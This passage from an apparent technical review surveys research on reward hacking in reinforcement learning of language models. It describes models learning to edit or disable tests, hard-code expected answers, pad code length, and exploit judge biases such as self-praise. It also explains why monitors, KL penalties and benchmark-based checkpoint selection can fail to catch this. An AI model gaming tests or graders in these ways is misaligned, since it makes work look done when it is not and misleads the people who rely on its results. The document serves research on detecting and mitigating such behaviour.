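The model trained without the monitor passed more tests overall on all three benchmarks, so a developer choosing between the two models by benchmark score would have picked the one that exploited the tests. Its lead on SWE-bench Verified was 12 points. Ai2 chose Tülu 3's checkpoints by benchmark score, which was a reasonable safeguard when the benchmarks were hard to exploit. That safeguard fails if the policy can use the same exploit in training and in evaluation.

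The rise in unflagged passes from 40.22 to 60.53 percent may overstate the improvement. The same monitor was used to penalize exploits and to measure them, so a policy that had learned to exploit tests without triggering it would count as clean. Counting every flagged success as a failure also understates the unmonitored model's ability, since it could probably have solved some of those tasks without exploiting the tests. An audit by people who hadn't designed the monitor would address the first problem, and rerunning the unmonitored model without network access would partly address the second.

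Some tasks had unclear instructions or tests that didn't match the instructions, so the team built a judge to find them. These faulty tasks were much more common among those that no attempt had solved. Training on the tasks left after filtering improved results on two of the benchmarks and left results on SWE-bench Verified about the same.

### Graders for web pages

Programs can't easily test whether a web page looks good, so the Qwen team used a language model to score pages against a rubric, a written list of criteria. The rubrics averaged 25.9 items and covered areas such as function, layout and appearance.

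In a test on 671 tasks, the judge ranked eight models much as people did, with rank correlations between 0.81 and 0.91. But on individual head-to-head comparisons, it agreed with people only 34 to 41 percent of the time, which would be close to chance if a tie counts as a third outcome. The team emphasizes the rankings, but reinforcement learning relies on the scores of individual responses, so the head-to-head agreement is probably more relevant to how exploitable the judge is.

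In training, policies learned to raise their scores by writing longer and longer code, exploiting the judges that read the source code and looked at fixed screenshots. Learned reward models have the same bias toward length.

The team addressed this with a judge that interacts with the page. One model plans clicks and other actions, a browser carries them out, and a second model scores the recording against the rubric. Policies trained with this judge reached higher test scores, and their output length stayed stable. The judge still receives the source code, so some bias toward length may remain. When the team used the judge to pick the best of four responses for fine-tuning, an intermediate version of Qwen3.7-Plus improved from 78 to 84 on an internal human evaluation.

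For everyday coding work with users, the team trained on feedback from conversations with its own engineers instead of a learned reward model. It argued that a stronger policy tends to exploit the gap between the reward model and what users want. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* had listed a learned reward model without this warning.

### Qwen3.5 and Nemotron 3

Less public detail is available on the newest Qwen models. The model card for Qwen3.5 4B describes reinforcement learning "scaled across million-agent environments" in a single line. *Qwen3.5*, an outside commentary on the release, calls the details sparse. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of methods for improving generated code, lists Qwen releases up to version 3.8 and marks the family as only partly open-weight.

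NVIDIA trains its Nemotron 3 models on many tasks at once. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) lists tasks including mathematics, science, competitive coding, instruction following, software engineering, search, chat and tool use. It shows benchmark scores rising steadily while Nano, the smallest model, trained on these tasks in a single run.

*Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes three stages of reinforcement learning for a larger model. The first uses verifiable rewards across all the environments. The second covers only software engineering, because those tasks are slow to run. The third uses human feedback to improve instruction following and the quality of interaction.

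NVIDIA says that mixing the environments helps prevent regressions on individual tasks. That addresses the problem in Tülu 3's GSM8K runs, where other skills declined, but not exploited tests, because a policy that exploits one environment earns the reward there whatever happens in the others. NVIDIA also runs the software engineering stage without the other environments to counterbalance it, and software engineering is where the Qwen team saw the most elaborate exploits.

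### Which older remedies carry over

Retraining in rounds carries over best. Meta collected new preferences on each version of Llama 2-Chat, and the Qwen team updates its list of suspicious patterns for much the same reason, since a stronger policy finds exploits that a weaker one did not. *The Verification Horizon* concludes that "no fixed reward function can remain effective as policy capability continues to grow". For coding agents, though, the new data has to cover how the agent worked, because human judgments of the final code would not reveal a copied fix.

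Averaging helps much less with test suites. It reduces errors that differ from one reward model to the next, but rerunning the same test suite gives the same result, and a copied fix passes every sound test. Averaging is useful when the tests are unreliable. For shorter coding tasks, Qwen3-Coder-Next had models write candidate tests and kept those on which independently generated solutions agreed most. This removes unusual errors but would not remove a mistake that most of the solutions share.

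The KL penalty is a weak defense because a model can learn to exploit a test with only a small KL divergence from its starting point. Suppose that the starting model uses an exploit in 1 percent of its responses and training raises this to 96 percent, while relative probabilities among the exploiting responses, and among the others, stay the same. The KL divergence is about 4.25, so at β = 0.05 the penalty is about 0.21 points. If a passed test is worth 1 point and the model passes half of its tests without the exploit, the exploit raises its average reward by nearly 0.5 points. The penalty would outweigh this gain only if β were above about 0.11.

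The gain from an exploit depends on how the reward is designed. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B in three environments that each contained a loophole, and the model began reward hacking without being prompted or fine-tuned to do so.

In one of these environments, a reward that looks reasonable can favor the exploit. The model answers medical questions in which the patient suggests a diagnosis that is wrong half of the time. It earns 1 point for agreeing with a physician's answer and 0.5 for agreeing with the patient when the patient is wrong. Always agreeing with the patient earns 0.75 on average, so a policy that ignores the suggestion has to be right more than 75 percent of the time to do better.

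### Countdown-Code: an exploit learned from a few examples

Researchers built these environments, and those described below, to be exploitable. The rates therefore measure how readily a model learns an available exploit, not how often the released Qwen models exploit tests in ordinary use.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) turns a number puzzle into a small coding task. The model has to combine given numbers, using each one once, to reach a target. It writes its answer in one file and can also edit a second file, which contains the test. The training reward depends on whether the test passes. A separate true reward, never used in training, depends on whether the answer solves the original puzzle. A response that earns the training reward but not the true reward counts as a hack. Gao and colleagues used the same design, but here the true score is exact.

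Only two of eight open-weight models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to hack when trained directly with GRPO. The researchers fine-tuned the other six on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, then ran the same training. They had kept every solution that passed the test, a common way to filter such data. About 1.2 percent of these, fewer than 200, passed because o4-mini had cheated.

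After fine-tuning on data with this small share of hacks, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B had hacking rates near zero, but reinforcement learning raised them to more than 96 percent in the final evaluation. Qwen3-4B stayed below 20 percent, and Llama 3.1 8B hardly hacked. A separate experiment with three smaller models held the fine-tuning data at 2,000 examples and varied the share of hacks between 5 and 20 percent. The models started hacking later at 5 percent than at higher shares, so the proportion of hacks matters, not just the amount of data.

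Meta's filter for Llama 3's coding dialogues had the same weakness, since it kept any dialogue that passed its checks and the model could change its own tests. The Countdown-Code result shows that a few such dialogues could matter if a developer later trained the model with reinforcement learning, though it doesn't show that Llama 3 learned to cheat.

The researchers tested whether the behavior carried over to other tasks by giving the trained models HumanEval problems with up to three tests visible and the rest hidden. GPT-5 nano, used as a monitor, looked for solutions that hard-coded the expected results. The table shows what share of the solutions that passed the visible tests were hard-coded.

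| Model | Before any of this training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.03 | 0.38 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 0.04 | 0.41 |

Qwen3-8B's rate was 0.03 after the fine-tuning and 0.17 after reinforcement learning. The models had learned to disable the test in the puzzle, but on HumanEval they copied expected answers into their code. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the models had learned a general disposition to exploit rewards rather than one trick. That is plausible, but the rates depend on the monitor's labels, which agreed imperfectly with human labels (0.60 to 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

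Removing the cheating examples before fine-tuning worked best. It kept hacking near zero, and the model solved about 78 percent of the puzzles honestly, more than with any other method. Penalizing detected hacks during reinforcement learning also worked, and larger penalties worked better. The penalty cut Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's hacking rate on HumanEval from 0.38 to as little as 0.15. Instructions not to change the tests reduced hacking but damaged honest performance, and the stricter version brought it to zero.

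Even with the largest penalty, a hack earned 0.25 points and an honest failure earned nothing, so a policy that couldn't solve a puzzle still scored higher by cheating. The penalty worked anyway, perhaps because the model could solve most of the puzzles and earned four times as much for a solution as for a hack.

### Results that depend on the environment

Other environments have produced very different hacking rates with the same family of models. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) tested two Qwen3 models on coding tasks in what its researchers call a hacking environment. Without mitigation, the hacking rate was 79.0 percent for Qwen3-4B and 75.2 percent for Qwen3-8B. The best mitigation, which changes how strongly training reinforces each response, lowered these rates to 18.1 and 16.0 percent. It also raised LeetCode scores from 11.5 to 20.1 for Qwen3-4B and from 14.0 to 24.5 for Qwen3-8B.

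By contrast, EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that it was harder than expected to get models to hack through reinforcement learning in an environment with about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit. The research group suspects that Qwen 3 models don't readily carry a habit of hacking from one coding problem to another, and it switched to OpenAI's GPT-OSS models, which carried it over more easily when fine-tuned on examples. In Countdown-Code one method works on every puzzle, but with 26 exploits a model has to learn that cheating in general is rewarded, which may explain part of the difference.

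### A judge with a known bias

Rubric-graded training is harder to study than training on tests, because no exact true score exists for an open-ended answer. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got around this by adding a flaw of their own to the judge:

training reward = clean score + 0.5 · b

The clean score comes from an ordinary judge model, Qwen3.5-27B, which grades each response against a rubric. The bonus b is 1 if the response shows a chosen feature and 0 otherwise. The four features were certain words, blessing phrases, praise of the response itself, and a particular format. Because the researchers recorded the clean score and the bonus separately, they could see when the policy started optimizing for the bonus.

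They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO in eight runs, pairing each of the four biases with each of two prompt sets, one on following instructions and one on health. In six runs, the training reward kept rising while the clean score stalled or fell. In the other two, the policy didn't learn to exploit the bias, probably because the favored feature was rare in that kind of response.

Hacking began at very different times across runs. On the instruction prompts, it started at about step 116 for favored words, 301 for format and 478 for self-praise. Wang and colleagues found that a policy discovered a bias sooner if the feature already tended to appear in good responses early in training. Rewarding good responses then also reinforces the feature, so the policy uses it more often even before it starts exploiting the bias. The pattern rests on only six runs, but it implies that policies first discover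 the biases that look most like quality.

Hacking also reduced performance on benchmarks in the same domain. The table compares Qwen3-4B's scores before training, after training on the clean score alone, and after training with the self-praise bonus, which reduced performance the most.

| Training prompts and benchmark | Before training | Clean score only | With self-praise bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
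| Instructions (IFBench) | 31.7 | 33.3 | 23.7 |
| Health (HealthBench) | 42.8 | 47.4 | 36.1 |

The clean score is a model's judgment and may have its own biases, so it can't show that a policy trained on it alone is free of hacking. The 0.5 bonus is also large, since the researchers counted any clean score above 0.5 as a success. A judge's natural biases may be weaker, in which case a policy would take longer to exploit them.

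Arena-Hard, a general benchmark in which a language model compares responses, didn't reliably detect the problem. The policy trained on instruction prompts with the self-praise bonus scored 10.5, while the one trained on the clean score alone scored 8.5. Wang and colleagues suggest that the comparing model may share the preference that the policy had learned to exploit. With health prompts, the policy trained with the bonus scored lower, at 8.5 compared with 10.6.
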